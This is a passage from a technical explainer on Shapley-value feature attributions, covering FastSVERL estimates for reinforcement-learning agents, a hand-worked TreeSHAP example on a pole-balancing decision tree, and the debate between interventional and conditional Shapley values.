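$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,a,S}\Bigl[\hat v_{\beta}(x_S,a)-\hat v_{\beta}(x_\emptyset,a)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i(x,a;\theta)\Bigr]^2,$$

with coalitions drawn according to KernelSHAP's weights. FastSHAP's correction then restores completeness. Beechey and Şimşek prove that behaviour and prediction attributions are exact for every state the agent visits, provided that both networks are flexible enough and training finds the best possible parameters. They have no such proof for returns, because nobody has shown in general that deep reinforcement learning converges.

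The characteristic model takes at least as long to train as the Shapley model, and its errors carry over into the Shapley model. A variant avoids training the characteristic model. At each training step, it samples one visited state $x'$ that agrees with $x$ on the features in $S$, and uses $\pi(a\mid x')$ in place of $\hat v_{\beta}(x_S,a)$. This sample is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the average over such states, so the best attributions stay the same. In Mastermind-222, the variant finished training before the standard method had started training its Shapley model, and it was as accurate as training with exact characteristic values.

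The variant draws $x'$ from stored states. In a large game, the only stored state that matches $x$ on many features may be $x$ itself, and then the draw is no longer a fair sample. The variant also saves little computation when explaining returns, since the network for returns accounts for most of it.

### Measured errors and unmeasured ones

In Mastermind-222, Beechey and Şimşek could compare the estimates with exact values. Over 20 runs, the mean squared errors for the behaviour characteristic, the return characteristic and the return attributions all fell below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, or ten percentage points for an action probability. Networks trained on another network's estimates were less accurate than those trained on exact values. Errors were also low in Mastermind-333, the largest Mastermind game with exact values for comparison,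 which has 15 features and more than 100,000 states. Exact values were available there only for behaviour and predictions.

Mastermind-463 has too many features to compute exact Shapley values, so there are none to compare the estimates with. The characteristic model for behaviour converged after about 1.2 million training updates and the Shapley model after about 700,000. Both figures were nearly the same for Mastermind-443, although Mastermind-463 has over 6,000 times as many states as Mastermind-443's roughly 43 million. In a separate test on grids of different sizes, however, the number of updates grew with the number of states and hardly at all with the number of features. The results may differ because a trained Mastermind agent visits only a tiny fraction of the possible boards.

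Convergence shows only that training has settled, and the final loss doesn't measure accuracy either. The characteristic model's loss stays above zero even when its outputs are perfect. A low loss for the Shapley model shows at most that it fits the characteristic model, which may be wrong. When features interact, even exact Shapley values leave some loss. In the parliament example, they miss the score of each party alone and of each pair by 1/3.

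### A sample explanation

Beechey and Şimşek show the behaviour attributions for one board in Mastermind-463. The agent has made four guesses and is about to try CCCB.

| Guess | Letters | Right place | Wrong place | Attributions for choosing CCCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AACA | 1 | 0 | Near zero |
| 2 | CCCC | 3 | 0 | Among the largest |
| 3 | CBCC | 2 | 2 | Among the largest |
| 4 | BCCC | 2 | 2 | Among the largest |
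| 5 and 6 | Empty | – | – | Near zero |

They suggest that this matches a sensible strategy, though they warn against over-interpreting it. Guesses 2 to 4 show that the code consists of one B and three Cs, so they consider the first guess redundant by this point.

But the first guess is needed to identify the code. Guesses 2 to 4 leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB, and only the clue from the first guess rules out CCBC, by showing that the third letter is C. The near-zero attributions could mean that the agent prefers CCCB for some other reason or that the estimate is wrong, and there is no way to tell which without exact values. Even if the first guess were redundant, that wouldn't explain a zero, since the vehicle's distance reading is redundant once the arrow is known and still gets half the credit.

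The attributions for the empty rows are more plausible. They are near zero, which Beechey and Şimşek take as a sign that the estimates respect nullity. This is weak evidence, because an empty row can be informative. In the smaller game, for example, the empty bottom row got credit for the agent's opening guess.

### Changing policies and old data

A sampled explanation is out of date as soon as the policy changes, but an explanation network can keep training alongside the agent. Beechey and Şimşek tested this simultaneous training in Mastermind-222 with attributions for the predicted return. They updated the explanation networks 1, 2, 10 or 50 times for each update of the agent.

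The errors all started low because an untrained agent's predictions barely depend on the board and an untrained Shapley model outputs attributions near zero. With 1 or 2 updates, the error then spiked as the agent's return rose sharply, but with 10 or 50 it stayed relatively low. An explanation that lags behind the agent is therefore least reliable when the agent is learning fastest, which is when a developer might most want to consult it. The ratio made little difference to behaviour attributions in a small grid, where errors were already low.

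Explaining the current policy from old data raises a related problem, because earlier policies visited different states. FastSVERL weights each stored step by

$$\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_t(a_t\mid x_t)},$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy that took action $a_t$ in state $x_t$. A step counts double if the current policy is twice as likely to take that action. An exact correction would compare how often each policy visits the state, but those frequencies are unknown. In Mastermind-222 the weights reduced the error of the characteristic model, though not to the level of fresh data. In the small grid, raw weights did worse than no weights, and dividing them by their sum in each batch did better than either. No weighting can make up for states that the earlier policies never reached.

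### Work from 2026

*ReShap* reduces the number of features before calculating attributions. A network condenses the screen of an Atari game into 16 numbers, as many features as the Minesweeper board has. The attributions apply to these 16 learned numbers, which need not correspond to anything a player would recognise. One agent in the Ms. Pac-Man tests took the same action in every recorded state, and its attributions were negligible, as they should be when the output never varies.

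*MeClear* (2026) samples orderings for language-model agents, with their stored memories as the players. Its analysis of the sampling error doesn't cover errors in the estimated characteristic function, which it takes as given.

Sampling can also become exact if many coalitions share the same output. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) studies features linked by a known causal graph, where $v(S)$ is the expected outcome after an intervention sets the features in $S$. Once a feature is set, anything that acts only through it no longer affects the outcome, so groups of coalitions have the same value. The paper's method evaluates one coalition per group and becomes exact once it has covered every group. The number of groups ranges from $n$ to $2^n$, depending on the graph. Decision trees allow a similar grouping, which a single pass over the leaves can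 find.

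## TreeSHAP step by step on a pole-balancing tree

TreeSHAP makes this single pass. Lundberg, a co-author of the SHAP paper, published it with two colleagues in 2018. A tree with two features has only four coalitions, so readers can check every step by hand.

Suppose an engineer records 100 states of an agent that balances a pole on a cart. Two of the features matter here. The pole's angle is above 0 when the pole leans right, and its angular velocity (velocity for short) is above 0 when the pole is turning right. The policy pushes right only if both are above 0, meaning the pole leans right and is still falling that way.

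| | Velocity above 0 | Velocity 0 or below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle above 0 | 30 (push right) | 10 (push left) | 40 |
| Angle 0 or below | 20 (push left) | 40 (push left) | 60 |

The tree for this policy tests the angle first. The 60 states with an angle of 0 or below go straight to a leaf that pushes left. The tree then tests the velocity of the other 40, sending 30 to a leaf that pushes right and 10 to another leaf that pushes left. The output is the probability of a push to the right, so it is 1 in the leaf that pushes right and 0 in the other two. This example explains the push to the right in a state where the angle and velocity are both above 0.

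### What the tree returns when features are missing

To compute its characteristic function, TreeSHAP follows the branch that the state would take at each test of a known feature. At a test of an unknown feature, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by the number of training states that went each way. This way of filling in unknown features, called path-dependent, needs only the counts stored in the tree, not the training data. Mitchell, Frank and Holmes (2020) point out in *GPUTreeShap* that C4.5, a tree-learning program from 1993, handles missing values in the same way.

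If neither feature is known, 40% of the weight passes the angle test and 75% of that passes the velocity test, so the output is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. If only the angle is known, all the weight reaches the velocity test and 75% passes, so the output is 0.75. If only the velocity is known, 60% of the weight ends in the first leaf, which outputs 0, and the other 40% reaches the push-right leaf, so the output is 0.4. If both are known, the output is 1.

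| Order in which the features become known | Angle adds | Velocity adds |
|---|---|---|
| Angle, then velocity | 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 |
| Velocity, then angle | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |
| Average (the attribution) | 0.525 | 0.175 |

The attributions sum to 0.7, the difference between the actual output of 1 and the 0.3 for an unknown state. The policy needs both features, but the angle gets three times as much as the velocity because only 40% of the states pass the angle test, while 75% of those that reach the velocity test pass it. Learning that the velocity is above 0 therefore changes the output less. Other ways of filling in the unknown features give different attributions for the same decision.

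### Saabas values and consistency

The first row of the table is itself an older explanation method, which Saabas described in a blog post, *Why model interpretation?*, for analysts who want to know why a forest of trees flagged a particular credit card transaction as fraud. Each node of a tree has an average output over the training cases that reached it. As an input moves down the tree, this average changes at every test, and the method assigns the change to the feature tested. In the pole tree the average goes from 0.3 to 0.75 to 1, so the Saabas values are 0.45 for the angle and 0.25 for the velocity.

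Saabas arrived at the method independently but later learned of a similar paper from about the same time, *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (2013). That paper took an existing procedure for computing feature contributions in forests that predict numbers and extended it to forests that predict classes.

Saabas values satisfy completeness, because the changes along a path add up to the difference between the root and the leaf. But they add features in only one order, that of the tests on the path. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) shows that this favours features tested near the leaves. For example, a tree might output 1 only if three independent yes-or-no features are all "yes", each with probability 1/2. Along the all-"yes" path, the average output goes from 1/8 to 1/4 to 1/2 to 1, so the Saabas values are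 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 from the root down. The features play identical roles, and their Shapley values are all 7/24. The bias is a problem in practice because learning algorithms usually put the most informative feature at the root.

A single fixed order also violates consistency, Lundberg and Lee's requirement that a feature's attribution must not fall when none of its marginal contributions do. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) show this in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* with two small trees that score a patient's risk. Model A gives 80 to patients with both a fever and a cough and 0 to everyone else. Model B gives the same scores plus 10 for any patient with a cough. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common. Model A tests for fever first, while model B tests for cough first because cough matters more in that model.

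| For a patient with both symptoms | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 20 | 25 |
| Actual output | 80 | 90 |
| Saabas value of cough | 40 | 25 |
| Saabas value of fever | 20 | 40 |
| Shapley value of cough | 30 | 35 |
| Shapley value of fever | 30 | 30 |

The cough's marginal contribution is 5 points higher in model B whether the cough becomes known first (25 instead of 20) or second (45 instead of 40), so its Shapley value also rises by 5. Its Saabas value falls by 15 because the cough moved from second place to first, and the method now uses the marginal contribution of 25 instead of 40. Someone comparing the models by their Saabas values would conclude that model B relies less on the cough.

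Large forests reduce the problem, since different trees test the features in different orders. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no features, Saabas values converge to the Shapley values as the number of trees approaches infinity, provided that the trees are fully grown and choose their tests completely at random. Real ensembles don't meet these conditions. They also report a survey in which people divided the credit for 12 predictions by simple models. The Shapley values matched the consensus almost perfectly for all 12, but the Saabas values did not. This suggests that people find the Shapley division natural when they can see the whole model, though the models had at most three features.

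TreeSHAP's consistency holds for the characteristic function defined above, which depends on the tree's layout as well as its outputs. Two trees with identical outputs can therefore have different attributions, as Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) acknowledge in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*.

Consistency also doesn't make Shapley values a reliable way to choose the most important set of features. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, score a set by the output when only that set is known minus the output when only the other features are known. They prove that with more than three features, every linear attribution method has some pair of sets it can't reliably rank. In the worst case, a test based on the attributions does no better than chance. This is because the $2^n$ outputs of the characteristic function contain much more information than $n$ attributions can.

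### One product per leaf

The calculation for the pole used all four coalitions. Using every coalition soon becomes impractical as features are added, but a tree doesn't require it because each leaf can be treated separately. The tree's output is the sum of its leaves' contributions, so by linearity a feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions for the individual leaves.

For one leaf with output $u$, each feature $i$ tested on the path from the root has two factors:

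- $z_i$, for when the feature is unknown, is the share of training states that take the path's branch at the tests of feature $i$. If there are several such tests, it is the product of their shares.
- $o_i$, for when the feature is known, is 1 if the state passes all of the path's tests of feature $i$ and 0 if it fails any of them.

The leaf's contribution to the characteristic function is then

$$v_{\text{leaf}}(S)=u\prod_{i\in S}o_i\prod_{i\notin S}z_i,$$

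where the products run over the features on the path. In the pole tree, only the leaf that pushes right has an output other than 0. Its factors are $z=0.4$ and $o=1$ for the angle, and $z=0.75$ and $o=1$ for the velocity. The four products are 0.4 × 0.75, 1 × 0.75, 0.4 × 1 and 1 × 1, which are the four outputs found earlier.

Features that are not on the path never change this product, so their share for this leaf is zero. They also don't affect the other features' shares, because in a random ordering of all the features, the ones on the path are still in random order among themselves. A tree may use hundreds of features, but a leaf at depth 6 involves at most six of them.

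When feature $i$ becomes known, its factor changes from $z_i$ to $o_i$ and the others stay the same. Its marginal contribution is therefore $(o_i-z_i)$ times $u$ and the product of the other factors. The Shapley weight depends only on the size of the coalition, so all coalitions of the same size can be added together first. With $d$ features on the path, the attribution for this leaf is

$$\phi_i=u\,(o_i-z_i)\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\frac{k!\,(d-1-k)!}{d!}\,E_k,$$

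where $E_k$ is the sum of the products of the other features' factors over all coalitions of $k$ of those features. Yang (2021), in *Fast TreeSHAP*, derives the algorithm from an equivalent formula.

For the angle, the only other feature is the velocity, so $E_0=0.75$ and $E_1=1$. Both weights are 1/2, so the angle's attribution is (1 − 0.4) × ½(0.75 + 1) = 0.525. The velocity's attribution is (1 − 0.75) × ½(0.4 + 1) = 0.175.

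The sum $E_k$ is the coefficient of $y^k$ in the product of the brackets $(z_j+o_j\,y)$, one for each of the other features, so it can be found without listing the coalitions. Choosing the second term in a bracket corresponds to putting that feature in the coalition, so the power of $y$ equals the number of features in the coalition. On a path with ten features, the other nine form 512 coalitions, but the product has only ten coefficients.

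Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Linear TreeShap*, use this polynomial to speed up the calculation. Their example is a tree that forecasts the chance of rain, and it shows what happens when several leaves have outputs other than 0. Half of the training cases have a temperature of 19 or below, for which the forecast is 0.5. Of the warmer cases, 60% are cloudy and have a forecast of 0.7. Of the warm and clear cases, 30% have a wind speed above 8 and a forecast of 0.6, and the rest have a forecast of 0.4. On a clear day with a temperature of 20 and a wind speed of 6, the forecast is 0.4, compared with an average of 0.552. The formula gives these attributions for each leaf:

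| Leaf | Forecast | Temperature | Cloud | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 or below | 0.5 | −0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 19, cloudy | 0.7 | 0.105 | −0.315 | 0 |
| Above 19, clear, wind above 8 | 0.6 | 0.027 | 0.036 | −0.099 |
| Above 19, clear, wind 8 or below | 0.4 | 0.122 | 0.156 | 0.066 |
| Sum | | 0.004 | −0.123 | −0.033 |

The day falls in the last leaf, but the other three leaves also affect the attributions because they contribute to the average output whenever a feature is unknown. The temperature's attributions almost cancel out. Its Saabas value is 0.052, thirteen times their sum, because the average forecast rises from 0.552 to 0.604 at the first test.

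### Extending and unwinding a path

Neighbouring leaves share most of their path, so multiplying out the brackets separately for every leaf and feature would repeat a great deal of work. TreeSHAP avoids this by updating a running list as it moves down the tree. The list has one number for each coalition size, because coalitions of different sizes need different Shapley weights.

After $d$ features, the number for size $k$ is

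$$w_k=\frac{k!\,(d-k)!}{(d+1)!}\,E_k,$$

where $E_k$ now covers all the features on the path so far. The list starts at the root with the single number $w_0=1$. When the path reaches a test of a new feature with factors $z$ and $o$, the operation EXTEND replaces the list with

$$w_k^{\text{new}}=\frac{(d+1-k)\,z\,w_k+k\,o\,w_{k-1}}{d+2}.$$

The first term is for coalitions of size $k$ that don't include the new feature, and the second is for coalitions of size $k-1$ that grow by including it. The fractions update the Shapley weights for the longer path.

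At each test, the algorithm follows both branches. On the branch the state would take, a new feature has $o=1$. On the other branch, it has $o=0$, so only coalitions in which the feature is unknown contribute there.

At a leaf, the attribution of a feature requires the list for all the *other* features on the path. The operation UNWIND produces this list by reversing the feature's EXTEND. The order in which features join the list doesn't affect the result, so UNWIND can remove any of them, not just the last. For the leaf that pushes right, the lists are as follows:

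| Step | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the root | 1 | | |
| Extend with the angle (z = 0.4, o = 1) | 0.2 | 0.5 | |
| Extend with the velocity (z = 0.75, o = 1) | 0.1 | 0.1917 | 0.3333 |
| Unwind the angle from the full list | 0.375 | 0.5 | |
| Unwind the velocity from the full list | 0.2 | 0.5 | |

To remove the angle, UNWIND starts with the largest coalition size. A coalition of size 2 must include the angle, so 0.3333 is 2/3 of the earlier number for size 1, which was therefore 0.5. The current number for size 1, 0.1917, combines coalitions with and without the angle. Those without it contribute 0.4 × 0.5/3 = 0.0667. The remaining 0.125 comes from those with it and is 1/3 of the earlier number for size 0, which was therefore 0.375.

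The algorithm then adds up the unwound list and multiplies the total by $(o-z)$ and the leaf's output. For the angle this gives (0.375 + 0.5) × 0.6 × 1 = 0.525, and for the velocity (0.2 + 0.5) × 0.25 × 1 = 0.175. The algorithm also visits the two leaves that push left, but their output is 0, so they add nothing.

The pseudocode for EXTEND in the 2019 preprint of *Explainable AI for Trees* has the wrong denominators in its fractions. With those denominators, the list after the angle would be 0 and 1 instead of 0.2 and 0.5. *GPUTreeShap* gives the correct fractions. The misprint didn't affect the released software, which Lundberg, Erion and colleagues checked against full enumeration on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

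### Repeated features

A path often tests the same feature more than once. Suppose that after the velocity test, the tree also tested whether the angle is above 5 degrees, and 20 of the 30 states passed. Treating the second angle test as a new feature would be wrong, because it would allow coalitions in which the angle is known at one test and unknown at the other.

TreeSHAP therefore searches the path for an earlier test of the feature. If it finds one, it unwinds the feature and extends the list again with the combined factors. For the leaf above 5 degrees, the angle's $z$ becomes 0.4 × 20/30 = 0.267. Its $o$ is 1 for a lean of 7 degrees, which passes both tests, and 0 for a lean of 3 degrees, which passes only the first.

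Mitchell, Frank and Holmes merge repeated tests of the same feature before the calculation starts. Together, a path's tests of a feature require its value to lie in a single range. Here, "above 0" and "above 5" reduce to "above 5". Merging the tests turns each path into a list of ranges, one for each feature.

### Many trees, and the cost

Most practical tree models add up or average the outputs of many trees. By linearity, the trees' attributions can be combined in the same way. Suppose a second tree pushes right whenever the velocity is above 0, as it is in 50 of the 100 states. For the state being explained, this tree's attributions are 0 for the angle and 0.5 for the velocity. A policy that averages the two trees has attributions of 0.2625 for the angle and 0.3375 for the velocity. These sum to 0.6, the difference between the policy's output of 1 for this state and its average output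 of 0.4.

This works only for the sum or average. If the model then applies a nonlinear function to the result, for instance to turn a score into a probability, the attributions explain the score. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues note that there is no simple way to convert them exactly into attributions for the probability.

The cost follows from counting the operations. Let $T$ be the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of leaves in a tree and $D$ the greatest depth. The running list has at most $D+1$ numbers, so one EXTEND or UNWIND takes a number of steps proportional to $D$. A tree with $L$ leaves has $L-1$ tests. Each test leads to two branches, with one EXTEND for each branch and at most one UNWIND to remove a repeated feature, so the work on the way down is proportional to $LD$. Each leaf needs one UNWIND for every feature on its path, which takes up to $D\times D$ steps, or $LD^2$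 for all the leaves. The work at the leaves dominates, and the total for all the trees is

$$O(TLD^2),$$

where $O$ means that the cost grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets. Without UNWIND, the algorithm would have to rebuild the list for each feature at each leaf. That takes up to $D^2$ steps per feature and $D^3$ per leaf.

The number of features in the data doesn't appear in this formula. Enumeration has to evaluate the tree for every coalition, and each evaluation may visit every leaf. With 20 features and a tree of depth 6 with 64 leaves, enumeration takes up to about 67 million leaf visits, while $LD^2$ is 2,304. Both figures leave out constant factors, but adding another feature would double the number of leaf visits and leave $LD^2$ unchanged unless the tree grew.

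### The same attribution as an integral

The sum over coalition sizes can also be written as an integral. Imagine that each feature becomes known at a random moment between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Every order of arrival is then equally likely, as the Shapley value requires. If feature $i$ arrives at time $t$, each other feature is already known with probability $t$, so its factor is on average $z_j(1-t)+o_j t$. Averaging over all arrival times gives the attribution for one leaf:

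$$\phi_i=u\,(o_i-z_i)\int_0^1\prod_{j\neq i}\bigl[z_j(1-t)+o_j\,t\bigr]\,dt.$$

The product again runs over the features on the path. For the push to the right,

$$\phi_{\text{angle}}=(1-0.4)\int_0^1\bigl[0.75(1-t)+t\bigr]dt=0.6\times0.875=0.525,$$

$$\phi_{\text{velocity}}=(1-0.75)\int_0^1\bigl[0.4(1-t)+t\bigr]dt=0.25\times0.7=0.175.$$

The two forms agree because multiplying out the product gives terms of the form $E_k\,t^k(1-t)^{d-1-k}$, and the integral of $t^k(1-t)^{d-1-k}$ from 0 to 1 is the Shapley weight $k!\,(d-1-k)!/d!$.

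The product is a polynomial in $t$, so the integral is exactly a weighted sum of the polynomial's values at no more than $\lceil d/2 \rceil$ fixed points. With two features on the path, the polynomial is linear, so one point is enough. The angle's integrand is 0.875 at $t=1/2$, so its integral is also 0.875.

This form also avoids a weakness of TreeSHAP on very deep trees. TreeSHAP has no sampling error, but UNWIND recovers the shorter list by repeated subtraction and division, which can amplify rounding errors. Using trees trained on small pictures of clothing, Wettenstein and colleagues measured how far the attributions' sum was from the total required by completeness. They found that TreeSHAP became unstable beyond a depth of 32. The factors in the integral all lie between 0 and 1, and the calculation only multiplies and adds them within each leaf's product, so rounding errors stay small.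 Some of the faster successors to TreeSHAP use the integral form for this reason.

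## One tree decision with four different attributions

The pole-balancing policy pushes right only if the angle and the velocity are both above 0, and a tree can check these conditions in either order. The tree above tests the angle first. A tree that tests the velocity first sends 50 of the 100 recorded states straight to a leaf that pushes left. It then tests the angle of the other 50, sending 30 to a leaf that pushes right and 20 to another leaf that pushes left. The two trees choose the same action in every possible state.

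Path-dependent TreeSHAP nevertheless explains them differently. Take the same state as before, with both features above 0. If only the angle is known, half the weight passes the velocity test, so the output is 0.5. If only the velocity is known, 60% of the weight passes the angle test, so the output is 0.6. The output is still 0.3 when neither is known and 1 when both are. The attributions are therefore

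$$\phi_{\text{angle}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.5-0.3)+(1-0.6)\bigr]=0.3,$$

$$\phi_{\text{velocity}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.6-0.3)+(1-0.5)\bigr]=0.4.$$

These attributions sum to 0.7, as they did for the angle-first tree. In that tree the angle had 0.525 and the velocity 0.175, so the ranking has reversed although the policy is the same.

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) gives a similar pair of trees and notes that they score almost the same on the measures learning algorithms use to choose splits. A few extra training cases could determine which one the algorithm produces. In an example from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), a feature's attribution is positive in one tree and negative in another that makes the same predictions.

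*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) cites an email in which Lundberg explained that TreeSHAP assumes features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". For the pole, this means the angle-first attributions would be correct for data in which 40% of states have an angle above 0 and, independently, 75% have a velocity above 0. The velocity-first attributions would be correct if the figures were 60% and 50%. In the recorded data, the figures are 40% and 50%, and the two features tend to be above 0 together.

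### Filling in from the recorded states

Interventional and conditional values use the data directly, so the layout of the tree doesn't affect them. The interventional rule keeps the known features fixed and draws the unknown ones from all 100 states. The velocity is above 0 in 50 of those states, so the average output is 0.5 when only the angle is known. The angle is above 0 in 40 of them, so the average output is 0.4 when only the velocity is known. The conditional rule averages over only the states that match the known features. Of the 40 states with an angle above 0, 30 also have a velocity above 0, so knowing only the angle gives 0.75. Of the 50 states with a velocity above 0, 30 also have an angle above 0, so knowing only the velocity gives 0.6.

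The interventional attributions are

$$\phi_{\text{angle}}=\tfrac12(0.2+0.6)=0.4,\qquad \phi_{\text{velocity}}=\tfrac12(0.1+0.5)=0.3,$$

and the conditional ones are

$$\phi_{\text{angle}}=\tfrac12(0.45+0.4)=0.425,\qquad \phi_{\text{velocity}}=\tfrac12(0.3+0.25)=0.275.$$

| Rule for unknown features | Output, angle only | Output, velocity only | Angle's attribution | Velocity's attribution | Sum |
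|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, angle first | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.525 | 0.175 | 0.7 |
| Path-dependent, velocity first | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.425 | 0.275 | 0.7 |

Each path-dependent row takes one output from the conditional row and one from the interventional row. When the known feature is at the root, the counts further down the tree come only from states that match the known value, so the average is conditional. When the unknown feature is at the root, the algorithm splits the weight between the branches before it reaches the known feature, so the average is interventional. The name "Conditional TreeSHAP", which some papers use for the path-dependent algorithm, is therefore misleading.

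The interventional rule can also draw unknown features in two ways. When neither feature is known, the calculation above draws whole states from the data, and 30% of them lead to a push right. Drawing the angle and the velocity separately would instead give 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the attributions would be 0.45 and 0.35, which sum to 0.8. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the two versions generally differ when features are correlated.

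### Interventional TreeSHAP

Interventional TreeSHAP compares the state being explained with one recorded background state at a time. For each coalition, it takes the coalition's features from the explained state and the rest from the background state. It then averages the resulting attributions over all background states, which is valid because Shapley values are linear.

For the pole there are only four kinds of comparison:

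| Background state | Number | Angle's share | Velocity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both above 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the angle above 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the velocity above 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither above 0 | 40 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The angle's average is (20 + 20)/100 = 0.4, and the velocity's is (10 + 20)/100 = 0.3.

In a larger tree, the algorithm finds these shares in one pass. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) gives a complete proof that this works, which the original TreeSHAP papers lacked. If the explained state and the background state take the same branch at a test, so does every mixture of the two, and the algorithm follows only that branch. If they take different branches, it follows both and records which state must supply the tested feature's value on each. If a later test on the same path separates the states on that feature again, the algorithm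 follows only the branch taken by the state already chosen for it.

Suppose that reaching a certain leaf with output $u$ requires $a$ features from the explained state and $b$ from the background state. Among these $a+b$ features, exactly one coalition reaches the leaf. A feature from the first group adds $u$ if it arrives after the rest of its group and before all of the second. A feature from the second group removes $u$ if it arrives after all of the first group and before the rest of its own. The shares of orderings in which this happens give

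$$\phi_i=\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\,u \quad\text{or}\quad \phi_i=-\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\,u$$

for features in the first and second group respectively. In the comparison with a state where neither feature is above 0, the leaf that pushes right needs both features from the explained state. So $a=2$, $b=0$ and $u=1$, and each feature gets 1/2.

For one background state, the SHAP software's running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree. With $B$ background states, $T$ trees and at most $L$ leaves per tree, the total time is $O(TBL)$. A tree with 64 leaves has 127 nodes, so 1,000 background states require up to 127,000 node visits. The corresponding figure for path-dependent TreeSHAP was 2,304. Wettenstein and colleagues say this efficiency is why it remains the most widely used version, despite its inconsistency. Using a small sample of background states is faster, but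 then the attributions depend on the sample.

The background also determines what the attributions explain. If it contains only the 70 states in which the policy pushes left, the attributions become 4/7 for the angle and 3/7 for the velocity. They now sum to 1 because they explain why the policy pushed right and not left. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing a rejected loan applicant with a reference person of the same age, so that age gets no credit and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change.

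### The case for interventional values

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used interventional ones as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation is the right definition. They considered a function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, where both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always have the same value. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is 1/2 above its average. Interventional values give this whole difference to $x_1$, while conditional values give 1/4 to each feature, even though the function ignores $x_2$.

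Adding a duplicate angle sensor that the policy never reads would similarly change the conditional attributions in the pole example, to 0.217 for the angle, 0.217 for the duplicate and 0.267 for the velocity. The velocity would then rank above the angle because part of the angle's credit goes to the unused copy. The interventional attributions would still be 0.4 for the angle and 0.3 for the velocity, with 0 for the duplicate.

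Janzing and colleagues justify the interventional rule causally. They distinguish an object's real properties from the numbers the model receives as inputs. The properties may influence one another, but the inputs certainly cause the output. Setting one input by hand doesn't change the others, so the others should keep their usual distribution. This reasoning doesn't require knowing how the properties are related.

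Their experiments add little to the argument. They tested linear models and found much smaller errors for interventional values, but they defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. For a linear model, that is the interventional Shapley value, so the comparison was circular.

Sundararajan and Najmi also object that conditional values can credit unused features. Shapley's nullity doesn't rule this out because it concerns the characteristic function, which here is a conditional average that an unused feature can change. They therefore require a zero for any feature the model ignores. They prove that, given a single reference input, the Shapley values of the mixtures described above are the only attributions that satisfy this and several further requirements. Two of these are that changing a feature's units must not change its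 attribution, and that raising a feature must not lower its attribution if the model's output never falls when that feature rises.

They also found a practical difficulty. If every value in the data is unique, as is likely with precise measurements, any one feature identifies the case. The conditional average then equals the full output once any feature is known, and all features get the same attribution. If the pole's angle and velocity were recorded to six decimal places, each would probably get 0.35. Averaging over similar cases avoids this, but in a model of diabetes progression the attributions depended on how similar the cases had to be.

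Sundararajan and Najmi's claim that conditional values also violate linearity is less convincing. In their example, the attributions for two functions don't add up to the attributions for the functions' sum, but Sundararajan and Najmi explain each function using only the features that appear in it. If both features are players throughout, linearity holds. One feature then gets 11.25 and 2 for the separate functions and 13.25 for the sum.

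### The case for conditional values

The interventional rule evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a handwritten digit in which pixels from other digits replace the unknown ones. The resulting images don't look like digits, and nothing in a network's training makes its output on them meaningful.

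They measured the effect on artificial data with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In 1% of cases, the first five readings pointed to the opposite value, and a forest of trees learned to detect these outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation should give the five largest attributions to those five readings. Interventional values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level, while conditional values failed far less often. Interventional values mix readings from cases with different hidden values, which creates new outliers that the forest also detects.

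In another experiment, they trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The average interventional attribution for sex fell to zero, while the conditional attributions of the two networks remained similar. Frye and colleagues think the zero hides a bias. A defender of interventional values could reply that the zero is correct, since changing only the recorded sex no longer changes the output. But other features can still reveal a person's sex, so the zero does not prove equal treatment.

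This reply does not work against deliberate manipulation. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes earlier work on models that base their predictions for real people entirely on a sensitive feature such as race. If such a model is changed to behave differently only on unrealistic combinations of feature values, the sensitive feature's interventional attribution can fall to zero. Conditional values are safe from this attack because they never use those combinations.

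Conditional values are harder to compute, however, because in large problems the averages have to be estimated with a statistical model. Frye and colleagues trained a network either to generate plausible values for the unknown features or, as in FastSVERL, to predict the average output directly. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values and When to Use Them* (2023) treats this estimation as the main disadvantage of conditional values. An error in the estimate could also give a feature credit that neither the model nor the data justifies.

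### True to the model or true to the data

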